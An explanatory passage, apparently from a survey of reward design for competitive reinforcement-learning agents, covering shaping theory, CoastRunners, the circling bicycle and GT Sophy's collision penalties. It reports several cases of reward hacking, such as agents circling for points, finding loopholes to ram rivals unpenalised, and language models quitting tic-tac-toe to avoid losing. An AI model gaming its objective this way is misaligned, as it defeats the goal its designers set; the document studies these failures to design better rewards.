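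One study compared these rewards in a small game in which two chess kings try to get past each other and faster wins are better. Agents rewarded only for the result were slow to stop making moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, sometimes until time ran out. Even at the end of training, they didn't resist as well as they could in lost positions. Agents with a hand-tuned reward for faster wins soon learned to play perfectly, and those rewarded by rank also learned to play perfectly after a slower start.

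This experiment directly compares a winner-only reward with a more detailed one, keeping the game and the basic learning method the same. All the rewards came at the end of the game, so the improvement came from what they measured, not how often the agent received them. However, the experiment doesn't test interference. In a race, a reward for margin could make interference worse, because it depends on the gap between the agent and its rival.

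### Avoiding the fight

If losing carries a penalty, an agent may prefer not to compete at all. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes this problem in a simulator where teams of soldiers, archers and healers fight, and each team receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Lee and colleagues say the penalty often makes agents so cautious that they avoid combat, but they report no experiment without it.

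The reasoning is simple enough. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss costs L and a draw is worth nothing. A team with a probability p of winning a fight should fight only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 1, the team needs a better than even chance of winning. With L = 3, it needs more than 75%, and with no penalty, any chance is enough. A team that has not yet learned to fight has a poor chance, so it learns to stay away and gets no practice.

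To discourage teams from avoiding combat, Lee and colleagues remove the safe draw. If time runs out, the team with more health left wins. If the teams are tied, the learning team loses, so avoiding contact altogether counts as a loss. But a team that lands one good hit can still run away for the rest of the game and win.

Similarly, in *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models prompted not to lose at tic-tac-toe often left the game instead of making a move.

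Dense rewards can cause the same problem. Teams in TABX also receive a gap term, a per-step reward for any change in the difference between their average health and the enemy's. In two scenarios where the enemy is very hard to hit, a team that comes within range takes damage, and loses reward, until it lands its first hit. An agent that follows the step reward will learn to keep its distance. Lee and colleagues got agents past this stage in one scenario by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

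### What a rival's crash is worth

A designer can deal with some of these problems more directly by changing what an agent gains when its rival fails. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three pursuing drones to catch a fourth, the evader, in nets. When the evader is caught, each pursuer gains 10 points and the evader loses 10. Any drone that crashes or leaves the arena loses 30, but its opponents gain nothing. They chose this rule so that the drones would learn to chase and escape rather than make each other crash.

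The rule removes the direct reward for a rival's crash but leaves a little of the motive to cause one. The evader earns 0.04 points for each step it survives, and the pursuers lose the same amount. A crash ends the episode, so if the evader crashes with 250 steps left, each pursuer avoids losing 10 points, which is as much as it earns for a catch. But if the evader expects to escape anyway, a pursuer's crash stops it from earning more points, so it has a reason to keep the pursuers in the air.

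Each side also learned to exploit the other's penalties. The evader soon learned to fly close to the walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow. Designers of car-racing agents have encountered similar loopholes. Gavin and Bronz added a penalty for the evader alone when it approached the edge of a smaller central zone. The pursuers then learned to drive it towards that edge, anticipating that it would not cross.

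Crashes remained common when the pursuers were weak. When the best evader faced pursuers that had trained only against a scripted target, one of the pursuers crashed while the evader kept flying in 84% of episodes. Against the best pursuers, this happened in about 8% of episodes, and they caught the evader in 88%. The weaker pursuers probably crashed because they couldn't handle such an agile target, so a high crash rate doesn't by itself show that the evader was trying to cause crashes. Gavin and Bronz didn't train any drones that earned points for a rival's crash, so the effect of their rule is unknown.

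In a fighting game, the designer can instead adjust the reward for harming the rival. FightLadder gives the formula behind the kind of *Street Fighter* reward that Ding describes. Leaving out an overall scaling factor, the reward at each step is

λ × damage dealt − damage received

plus a bonus or penalty at the end. The weight λ is the number of points of damage an agent should be willing to take in order to inflict one. The examples below leave out the final bonus or penalty and assume that each fighter starts with 100 points of health.

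| What happens | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fighter lands a blow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each takes 50 damage | −25 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent loses, dealing 90 and taking 100 | −55 | −10 | 170 |
| The agent wins, dealing 100 and taking 90 | −40 | 10 | 210 |

At λ = 1, the two fighters' rewards for damage cancel out. At λ = 3, both gain from trading blows, and even a narrow loser earns more by fighting than by keeping away, unless the penalty for losing exceeds 170. A high λ is therefore one remedy for the caution that Lee and colleagues describe. At λ = 0.5, an agent does better to avoid an even fight, and only the win bonus can make a narrow victory worthwhile.

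Li, Ding and colleagues use λ = 3 by default for three of their five games, including *Street Fighter II*, and λ = 1 for the other two, because these values worked well in practice. They report no experiment that varies λ.

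## The boat race and the bicycle: when a per-step reward replaces the goal

A per-step reward can lead an agent to abandon the contest, as happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players are meant to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

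The agent gained nothing when the other boats lost, but it still ran into them, presumably because it lost few points by doing so. A per-step reward that ignores rivals therefore removes one incentive to hit them, but it doesn't teach the agent to avoid collisions.

Adding a reward for finishing would not have fixed this, because the boat could circle until just before time ran out, then finish and collect both rewards. A bonus for winning would be better, since the boat would have to finish before its rivals, but the bonus would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one turn of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 30 points, and that the rivals finish with five minutes left. A boat that finishes ahead of them gives up about 900 points, so with a win bonus of 500 it would still score more by circling.

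### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a similar problem. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

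In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short path with a goal at the end. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each step forward.

| Extra reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
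| +3 for a step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 for a step forward, −3 for a step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

In the second row, the agent gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so without discounting its best strategy is never to reach the goal. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the agent can always gain more by delaying its arrival. In the third row, the extra rewards cancel, so going back and forth lowers the agent's total reward by exactly as much as it did without them.

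### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the idea in the third row into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (*Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with an earlier version of the result, in 1975.)

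The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Suppose that an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The extra rewards, each discounted for its delay, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, so

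total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't affect Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, because they come after it. If the potential of the last state is zero, the extra rewards lower every policy's return by Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best before is still best.

Suppose a bicycle rides a loop through four points that are 100, 80, 60 and 80 metres from the goal, then returns to the first. If the agent earns a point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away, it collects 40 points per loop. If the reward is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting, the four steps earn +20, +20, −20 and −20, which sum to zero. The reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners is not potential-based. DeepMind (2020) describes it as the wrong kind of shaping reward, one that changed the best policy. To make it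 potential-based, the game would have to subtract the points when the targets reappeared, because the boat is then in the same situation as before.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. A per-step reward that breaks the rule might still be harmless in a particular race, but the designer would have to check.

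Designers can instead use any per-step reward that helps and shrink it to zero during training, as Bansal and colleagues did with their wrestlers. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method of this kind that also preserves the best policy.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run, and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based reward terms were less sensitive to changes in scale than ordinary ones, which makes them easier to tune.

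### The potential of the last state

The proof holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, which is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end the episode in either of two states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, so without discounting it receives 1,000 for reaching the first and 110 for reaching the second. For any discount factor above about 0.1, it wrongly chooses the first.

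Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The two endings are then worth 0 and 100 again, because the last step subtracts any potential the agent has built up.

If every episode ends in the same state, giving that state a non-zero potential is harmless because it adds the same amount to every undiscounted return. But a race can end in different states, such as 10 seconds ahead or 10 seconds behind, and a potential based on the gap gives those states different values.

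### Several learners at once

In a race between learners, the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, so the theorem needs restating. The usual substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the original theorem applies.

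Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved this, even when each agent has its own potential. They proved the converse too, that for any other added reward there may be a game where the equilibria change. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in games without randomness, replacing the reward with one that ranks outcomes in the same order also preserves the equilibria.

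Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed that for a common family of learning methods, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's initial estimate of that state's value. An agent that starts with higher estimates for some states tries them more often, and the other agents then learn from different experiences. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, this could change the joint policy the agents settled on.

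In one small game, two agents each make two choices. The first agent can take a safe route, which pays both of them 9, or a risky one, on which they get 10 if their second choices match and −10 if they don't. Both the safe 9 and the matched 10 are equilibria. A potential that favours the risky route should make the agents more likely to practise matching and end up with 10. But Grześ points out that if the mismatched ending keeps a large potential, that ending also becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, a potential of 20 is enough, because −10 plus 20 equals the payoff for matching.

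Potential-based shaping can therefore reduce interference only if the race already has an equilibrium without it. In the push-or-block example with a winner-only reward, the only equilibrium is for both cars to block, and no potential can change that. If racing without blocking were also an equilibrium, a well-chosen potential might steer the cars towards it.

### Three step terms for a race

Consider a three-lap race, without discounting, against a rival who takes 90 seconds for every lap. The agent has two tactics:

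- Sprint: laps of 86, 90 and 95 seconds. The agent leads by 4 seconds after each of the first two laps, then loses by 1 second.
- Save: laps of 94, 90 and 85 seconds. The agent trails by 4 seconds after each of the first two laps, then wins by 1 second.

The table gives the total of each per-step reward term over the race, before any win bonus, and what the agent would gain if the rival lost a second on the first lap.

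| Step term | Sprint | Save | Gain if the rival loses a second on lap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus own lap time | −271 | −269 | 0 |
| Lead at the end of each lap | 7 | −7 | 3 |
| Change in the lead on each lap | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the lead, final potential set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward of minus the lap time is a change in potential if the potential is defined as minus the time elapsed since the start. The final potential is then minus the total race time, which is far from zero and depends on how the agent drove, so the term adds a second goal, finishing fast, to the goal of winning. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the agent's accumulated time penalty at the finish and remove any reason to drive faster than winning requires.

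A reward equal to the lead at the end of each lap, the kind of gap reward Fieni and colleagues used, is not potential-based, because its total depends on more than where the race starts and ends. A car that leads by 4 seconds twice and then wins by 1 gets 9 points, while a car that trails by 4 seconds twice and then wins by 1 gets −7, although both start level and finish with the same lead. This can change which tactic is best. Sprinting loses the race but earns 14 points more than saving, so the agent will sprint and lose unless the win bonus is above 14.

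The agent in this example receives its lead in seconds as a reward once per lap, so the number of rewards is fixed. If it received that reward every second instead, the car in front would collect more reward in a longer race. Like the boat in the lagoon, a leader that could hold up its rival would then have a reason to delay the finish, in this case by slowing both cars down.

Rewarding the change in the lead works better because the rewards add up to the final lead minus the starting lead, so it doesn't matter when the agent gains a second. But the lead is the potential here, and unless the designer sets the potential to zero at the finish, the agent's goal also includes the size of its final lead.

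With the final potential set to zero, the sprinter receives +4, 0 and −4, and the saver receives −4, 0 and +4. Both totals are zero, so only the win bonus distinguishes the two tactics. The agent gets feedback during the race, but it has the same incentives as under a winner-only reward, including the incentive to interfere. The zero in the last column of the table covers only the step term, so the agent still collects the bonus if the rival's lost second turns a defeat into a win.

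A per-step reward can weaken the motive to interfere only if it changes which policy is best. A reward based on the agent's own time does this only because it fails the condition on the last state.

Discounting makes another mistake possible. The formula multiplies the new potential by γ, but a designer who rewards the plain change in the lead leaves that factor out. With γ = 0.99 and a steady lead of 10 seconds, the plain change gives a reward of 0 per lap, while the formula gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. Without this small penalty for holding a lead, the potentials no longer cancel, and seconds gained early count for more than seconds gained late.

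### Time penalties and quitting early

One of the simplest per-step rewards is a fixed penalty. Klassen describes an agent that crosses a square grid to the opposite corner and loses 1 point per step. On a ten-by-ten grid, the goal is 18 moves away. Moves sometimes go astray, so the agent takes about 22 steps and loses about 22 points, while an agent that wanders for 200 steps loses 200. The penalty encourages the agent to finish quickly because it stops losing points only when it reaches the goal.

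In a race, crashing may also end the per-second penalty. Suppose a car loses 1 point per second, gains 50 for finishing, loses 100 for crashing, and could crash 5 seconds from now.

| Driver | Time needed to finish | Score if it finishes | Score if it crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 100 seconds | −50 | −105 |
| Beginner | 300 seconds | −250 | −105 |

The trained driver does better to finish and the beginner does better to crash. Finishing is worthwhile only if

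finish bonus + crash penalty > penalty per second × extra seconds on the track

The extra time is 95 seconds for the trained driver and 295 for the beginner, compared with 150 points on the left-hand side. A designer who checks the reward only against a competent driver will find nothing wrong with it, but every agent starts as a beginner, and this one may learn to crash at once and never become competent. The crash penalty also has to grow with the length of the race. If an hour and a half remained and the finish bonus stayed the same, the penalty would have to exceed 5,345 points.

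The designer can avoid this by penalizing a crashed car for all the time left on the clock. With a limit of 400 seconds, a car that crashes then loses at least 400 points, so even the beginner scores higher by finishing. The problem does not arise in a race with a fixed number of laps and no crashes, as in the Formula 1 simulation. Giving the agent a point for every second on the track, instead of taking one away, creates the opposite problem, because the agent then has a reason to stay out there, like the humanoid wrestlers that earned points for standing.

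### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes agents trained with a per-step reward of the wrong size and no reward for winning. Two agents move around a board of 100 tiles and paint each tile they stand on. An agent can also lock a tile so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent holding more tiles after 250 steps wins.

Singh's first version gave no reward for winning. On every step, it gave an agent 0.05 points for each lock the agent had made so far. Like a reward based on the lead instead of the change in the lead, this counted the same gain repeatedly. An agent that placed five locks by step 50 got 50 points for them over the remaining 200 steps, whereas it got 0.1 for gaining a tile. Singh reports that total rewards ranged from −10,000 to +10,000. The lock bonus alone can't explain that range, since an agent that made a lock on every step would get only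 about 1,570 points from it. After 84,000 games, the agent won 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

The corrected reward is

0.1 × net tiles gained + 0.5 × new locks, plus 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end

The five locks now earn 2.5 points, and only once. Singh also fixed three other faults, and the agent's win rate against the random opponent rose to 73.5% after 8,000 games. By 12,000 games it had fallen to 21.6%, because the two learners had adapted so closely to each other that they no longer played well against anyone else. Their results against each other stayed near 50% and did not show the decline. Replacing the opponent with a random player in a fifth of the training games raised the average win rate to 77.1% over ten training runs.

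Singh then removed the fixes one at a time, with a single training run for each.

| Version | Win rate against a random opponent |
|---|---|
| All fixes, average of ten runs | 77.1% |
| All fixes, run with the same random seed as the versions below | 93.9% |
| No reward for winning or losing | 87.1% |
| No random opponents in training | 21.6% |
| Inputs not rescaled to a common range | 12.6% |
| Credit for actions based on the rest of the game instead of mainly the next 20 or so steps | 9.6% |

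Removing the reward for winning lowered the result by 6.8 percentage points compared with the matching run. The ten full runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, so a difference of that size could easily be luck. The agent could do without the reward for winning because the per-step reward already encouraged nearly the same behavior. Net tiles gained add up to the number of tiles an agent holds at the end, and the agent with more tiles wins. The targets in CoastRunners had no such connection to finishing the race. A random opponent is also easy to beat, and the reward for winning might matter more in close games, where an agent has to choose between another lock and the tile that decides the result.

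The evidence on reward scale is weaker than Singh's summary suggests. The summary lists the oversized lock bonus among five faults that each contributed critically to the first agent's failure, but Singh never reintroduced that fault by itself, so the experiments can't show how much of the damage it did. Singh also never trained an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing.

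## Gran Turismo: progress, passing and penalties for collisions

GT Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, also learned without any reward for winning. In October 2021, a team of four copies of the agent beat four of the world's best players of *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic PlayStation racing game. The agent received a reward ten times a second, based on its own progress, its distance from nearby rivals and its collisions. Sony AI had to revise the collision penalties several times, because some versions of the agent rammed rival cars and other versions got out of their way.

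### The reward, part by part

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) give a formula for each part of the reward. The total reward is a weighted sum of these parts, with weights they tuned by hand for each of three tracks.

| Part | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line of the track, or 0 while off the course |
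| Off course | −(time off the course) × speed² |
| Wall | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | −(sum over the four tyres of slip ratio, capped at 1, × slip angle) |
| Passing | Sum over nearby opponents of dᵢ − dᵢ′ |
| Any collision | −1 while touching another car |
| Rear end | −(difference in velocity)² for each car ahead that the agent is touching |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or for any collision in a bend unless the other car ran into the back of the agent |

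In the passing row, dᵢ is how many metres opponent i is ahead of the agent (negative if behind), and dᵢ′ is the same distance one step later. Only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind count.

The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, where cars exceed 300 km/h. There, Wurman and colleagues also dropped the tyre-slip penalty and made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of speed squared. In the first and last chicanes, which are easy to cut, they doubled the off-course penalty and switched off the passing reward.

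The first four parts of the reward don't depend on other cars. With these alone, GT Sophy learned within a day or two to lap faster than 95% of the human players in a reference group, and it eventually beat the best human lap times on all three tracks. But the reward for progress gave it too little incentive to win a race. The agent learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough, because it could collect large rewards that way without risking a crash.

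### What a rival's lost metre is worth

The passing reward gives the agent a reason to overtake, but it depends on the gap between the cars, so the agent also earns reward when a rival loses ground. Wurman and colleagues made the agent lose reward when a rival gained ground, partly to encourage defensive driving. This loss also stops the agent from collecting reward by passing the same car repeatedly, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting the same targets for points.

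How strongly this reward encourages interference depends on the weights and the traffic. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same reward for a later agent, weighting progress at 1 and passing at 3. The table applies those weights to the push-or-block example, with metres in place of seconds. Pushing gains the agent 1 metre, while blocking sets it back 0.5 metres and sets one rival back 2 metres.

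| Opponents in range | Push | Block one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 22 | −5 |

With one opponent nearby, the two tactics are equally good, and any passing weight above 3 would make the block better. In traffic, pushing is much better, because it gains ground on every car while the block slows only one. But if the block held up all seven cars, it would earn 31.

The 20-metre limit also discourages interference, because the agent gains nothing by slowing a rival that is further behind than that. At 300 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in about a quarter of a second. Fieni and colleagues' gap reward has no such limit.

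GT Sophy could hardly have learned from a win bonus, because its training episodes lasted at most 150 seconds and never reached the end of a race. Its discount factor also halved the value of a reward for every 6.6 seconds of delay. This discounting may help explain why, as Wurman and colleagues noticed, GT Sophy passes at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to pass it back. If the agent gains 10 metres and loses them 5 seconds later, the loss counts as only 5.9 metres at the time of the pass, so the pass still yields a net positive reward.

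### An earlier overtaking agent

A year before the paper on GT Sophy, Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simpler reward of the same kind:

progress − c₁ × speed² while touching a wall − c₂ × speed² while touching a car + c₃ × metres gained on nearby opponents

An agent that can't drive fast hardly ever overtakes, so Song and colleagues trained theirs in three stages. It learned to drive alone, then to overtake with both collision weights at 0.005, and then to overtake more carefully with both at 0.01. In a test with five cars ahead of it, the agent in its fastest run passed them all sooner than an expert human player did, but it hit the other cars and the walls more.

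The penalty for hitting a car depends on the agent's own speed, which is a poor measure of how badly it drove. GT Sophy's rear-end penalty uses the difference between the two cars' velocities instead. For two made-up collisions, these are the penalties before weighting:

| Collision from behind | Own speed squared | Difference in velocity squared |
|---|---|---|
| Light touch: agent at 55 metres per second, rival at 54 | 3,025 | 1 |
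| Hard shove: agent at 20 metres per second, rival at 10 | 400 | 100 |

The earlier formula penalizes the agent more than seven times as heavily for the light touch as for the shove, while the later one penalizes it 100 times as heavily for the shove as for the touch.

### Three versions of the collision penalty

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains how the team arrived at GT Sophy's penalties. The team first penalized the agent for any collision, whoever caused it. In races against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove around the track alone.

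The agent's caution makes sense under this reward. Suppose that holding its position beside a rival is worth 20 points and that any contact costs 500. The agent does better to give way if

chance of contact × 500 > 20

which means a chance above 4%. A clumsy driver with a 10% chance of contact should give way, even if the rival would be to blame.

The team next tried to penalize only collisions that the agent caused. It considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, it wrote rules by hand, using the examples it had and conversations with race stewards, the officials who judge incidents. In every version of the rules, the agent found loopholes that let it hit opponents without a penalty.

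Just over a week before the first public event, the team tested its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's players again. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that officials would throw them out of a real event for poor sportsmanship. So a reward given at every step, with no bonus for winning, still produced the kind of behaviour Fieni and colleagues blame on a pure winner reward. Sony AI never trained GT Sophy on a winner-only reward, so we can't tell whether that would have made the behaviour worse.

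In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. The agent received a small penalty for every collision and larger ones for more serious kinds. These penalties are the last three rows of the reward table. The small penalty applies regardless of blame, so the agent can't avoid it by making another car cause the collision. For example, if the agent braked sharply in a bend and the car behind ran into it, neither the rear-end penalty nor the unsporting-collision penalty would apply, but the agent would still receive the small one.

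Penalizing every collision had made the agent timid before, but this time it did not. Sony AI credits better driving around other cars and better training opponents. By the calculation above, even if a collision costs 500 points, a skilled driver with a 2% chance of contact expects to lose only 10 by staying beside its rival, so it should hold its position.

### What stewards see

The game signals when two cars touch but not who was at fault. Stewards judge fault from the context, including how the contact affected both cars in the next few moments. In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, project lead Peter Wurman says that the rules contain "fuzzy words" that were hard to turn into a program. For instance, a driver may not block a legitimate chance to pass, but the rule doesn't define "legitimate".

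Blame also doesn't always fall on the driver who made the mistake. If a human brakes for a corner slightly earlier than GT Sophy expects, GT Sophy may hit the car from behind and take the penalty. An agent that trains only against copies of itself never learns to allow for early braking, because the copies brake where it would. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including earlier agents and the slower drivers built into the game.

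People who know the game disagree about what good racing looks like. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten of them to compare pairs of agents and choose the one that better combined winning with fair driving. Any two people agreed about 79% of the time, so a formula that matched one person's choices perfectly would still often differ from another's.

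Some of GT Sophy's sportsmanship came from human selection instead of the reward. The published reward has no penalty for blocking without contact, and its passing term favours blocking. Automatic tests removed the slow and accident-prone policies from the thousands saved, a committee reviewed the rest, and test drivers raced against the finalists. Wurman and colleagues still saw the agent block cars behind it and disturb their slipstream, both of which can be fair racing.

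### A loss and a rematch

In the first event, on 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four top Japanese players on three tracks. First place earned 10 points, second earned 8, and so on down to 1 for eighth. The race at Sarthe counted double.

| GT Sophy's points against the humans' | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

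After the rushed changes to make the agents less aggressive, they lost at Sarthe, partly because they were too timid. On the last lap, one of them passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, but when he attacked on the next straight, it braked and let him through. The agents also slowed unnecessarily when a car was about 30 to 75 metres ahead.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes most of this to the training rather than the penalties. The training opponents were too slow to catch up once GT Sophy had passed them, so it had little practice at being attacked, and it had rarely met cars at medium distances. The team trained opponents that were faster but well-behaved, added the missing situations, and introduced a test that rejected policies that braked under pressure. The team also enlarged the neural network and made small changes to the reward,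 so the result can't be attributed to any single change.

In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy took the first two places in every race. The start at Sarthe had been chaotic in tests against humans, so for the first 2,100 metres the agents used a policy chosen for clean starts, then switched to a more competitive one. The car that started first still collided with a human driver in the opening chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

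The agents don't seem to have won by hitting their opponents more often. In July, the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one penalty. At Sarthe in October, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to show whether the agents drove more or less cleanly than before.

### Removing one part at a time

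Wurman and colleagues also trained versions of GT Sophy with parts of the reward missing. Removing the off-course penalty made the agent slower and less likely to stay within the track limits. Its average lap time at Maggiore rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the limits fell from 98% to 90%.

In the other tests, teams of four raced at Sarthe for a total of 39 points, so 19.5 points was a tie. Agents trained with the full reward averaged 19.73 points against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy. Without the passing term, the average fell to 14.88. The passing term helped the agents compete, but the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from overtaking and how much from holding rivals back.

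Removing only the penalty that applied to any collision, or removing all the collision penalties, made the agents notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike. Only the reward changed, so this is good evidence that the penalties restrained the agents.

The opponents that agents trained against also affected how cautiously they drove, even with the same rewards and penalties. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced GT Sophy and had middling scores. Those that trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. By the earlier calculation, aggressive opponents raise the chance of contact, so giving way is more often the better choice.

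### Later Gran Turismo agents

GT Sophy receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars. Lee and colleagues trained an agent that receives only a view from the front of its own car and readings from its own sensors. This agent started last against 19 built-in drivers on three tracks, and its winning margins were generally larger than those of a human champion.

Besides the weights for progress and passing, its reward includes a fixed penalty of 6 for contact and a further penalty based on the cars' difference in speed. If the fixed penalty applies at every step, as GT Sophy's does, a 0.3-second bump loses the agent 18 points before the speed-based penalty. The agent recovers those 18 points if the bump sets one nearby rival back 6 metres. At Sarthe, the agent spent more time in contact with other cars than the human champion or a version of GT Sophy. Lee and colleagues think GT Sophy's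 more precise perception helped it avoid collisions at the first corner. They didn't vary the weights, so their results don't show whether the reward made the agent more aggressive.

Ma and colleagues had a language model write the reward. They told it to produce an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, it wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A model that can interpret video then compared the agents in pairs, and a person commented on the winner of these comparisons before the next round. The video model's choices matched those of human judges about 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other.

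All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed rewarded progress and discouraged collisions. About 59% rewarded clean overtaking, a similar share rewarded gaining places, and 15.5% included a bonus for crossing the finish line. They judged the final agents by limits on time in contact with other cars and time off the course, based on the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole process ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within the limits. Three of them finished in better places than GT Sophy. When a language model replaced the person who gave feedback, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits. Human comments evidently kept the driving cleaner, but the limits cover both collisions and leaving the track, so the difference can't be attributed to aggression alone.

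The GT Sophy reward that Ma and colleagues used for comparison shows that Sony AI has returned to judging who is to blame for collisions. One penalty applies only when the agent seems to be at fault, and grows with the square of the difference in velocity. The reward also keeps a constant penalty for any collision, so an agent wrongly judged blameless no longer avoids a penalty altogether.

More recent agents let a user adjust their driving after training. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) give the agent the reward weights as part of its input and vary them during training, so that one agent learns many styles. The user adjusts aggressiveness by changing the size of a zone around each opponent in which the agent receives a penalty. Overtaking and defending have separate weights, so in principle a user could encourage passing without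 also rewarding the agent for holding rivals back, which GT Sophy's passing term does not allow. The paper's main Gran Turismo experiments test control over tyre wear and fuel use, not aggression.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of how the weights affect aggression. The researchers used an adjustable agent of this kind to record 79 drives, and ranked pairs of them from aggressive to timid. They then fitted the weights for overtaking and collisions to those rankings, kept the rest of the reward unchanged and trained new agents. Each agent started last against 19 built-in drivers, in races with 552 different cars.

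| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Driving compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Aggressive | 2.7 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.1 | More collisions and more trips off the track, with no significant change in overtaking attempts or finishing place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.2 to 4.9 | Fewer collisions, trips off the track and overtaking attempts, and a worse finishing place |

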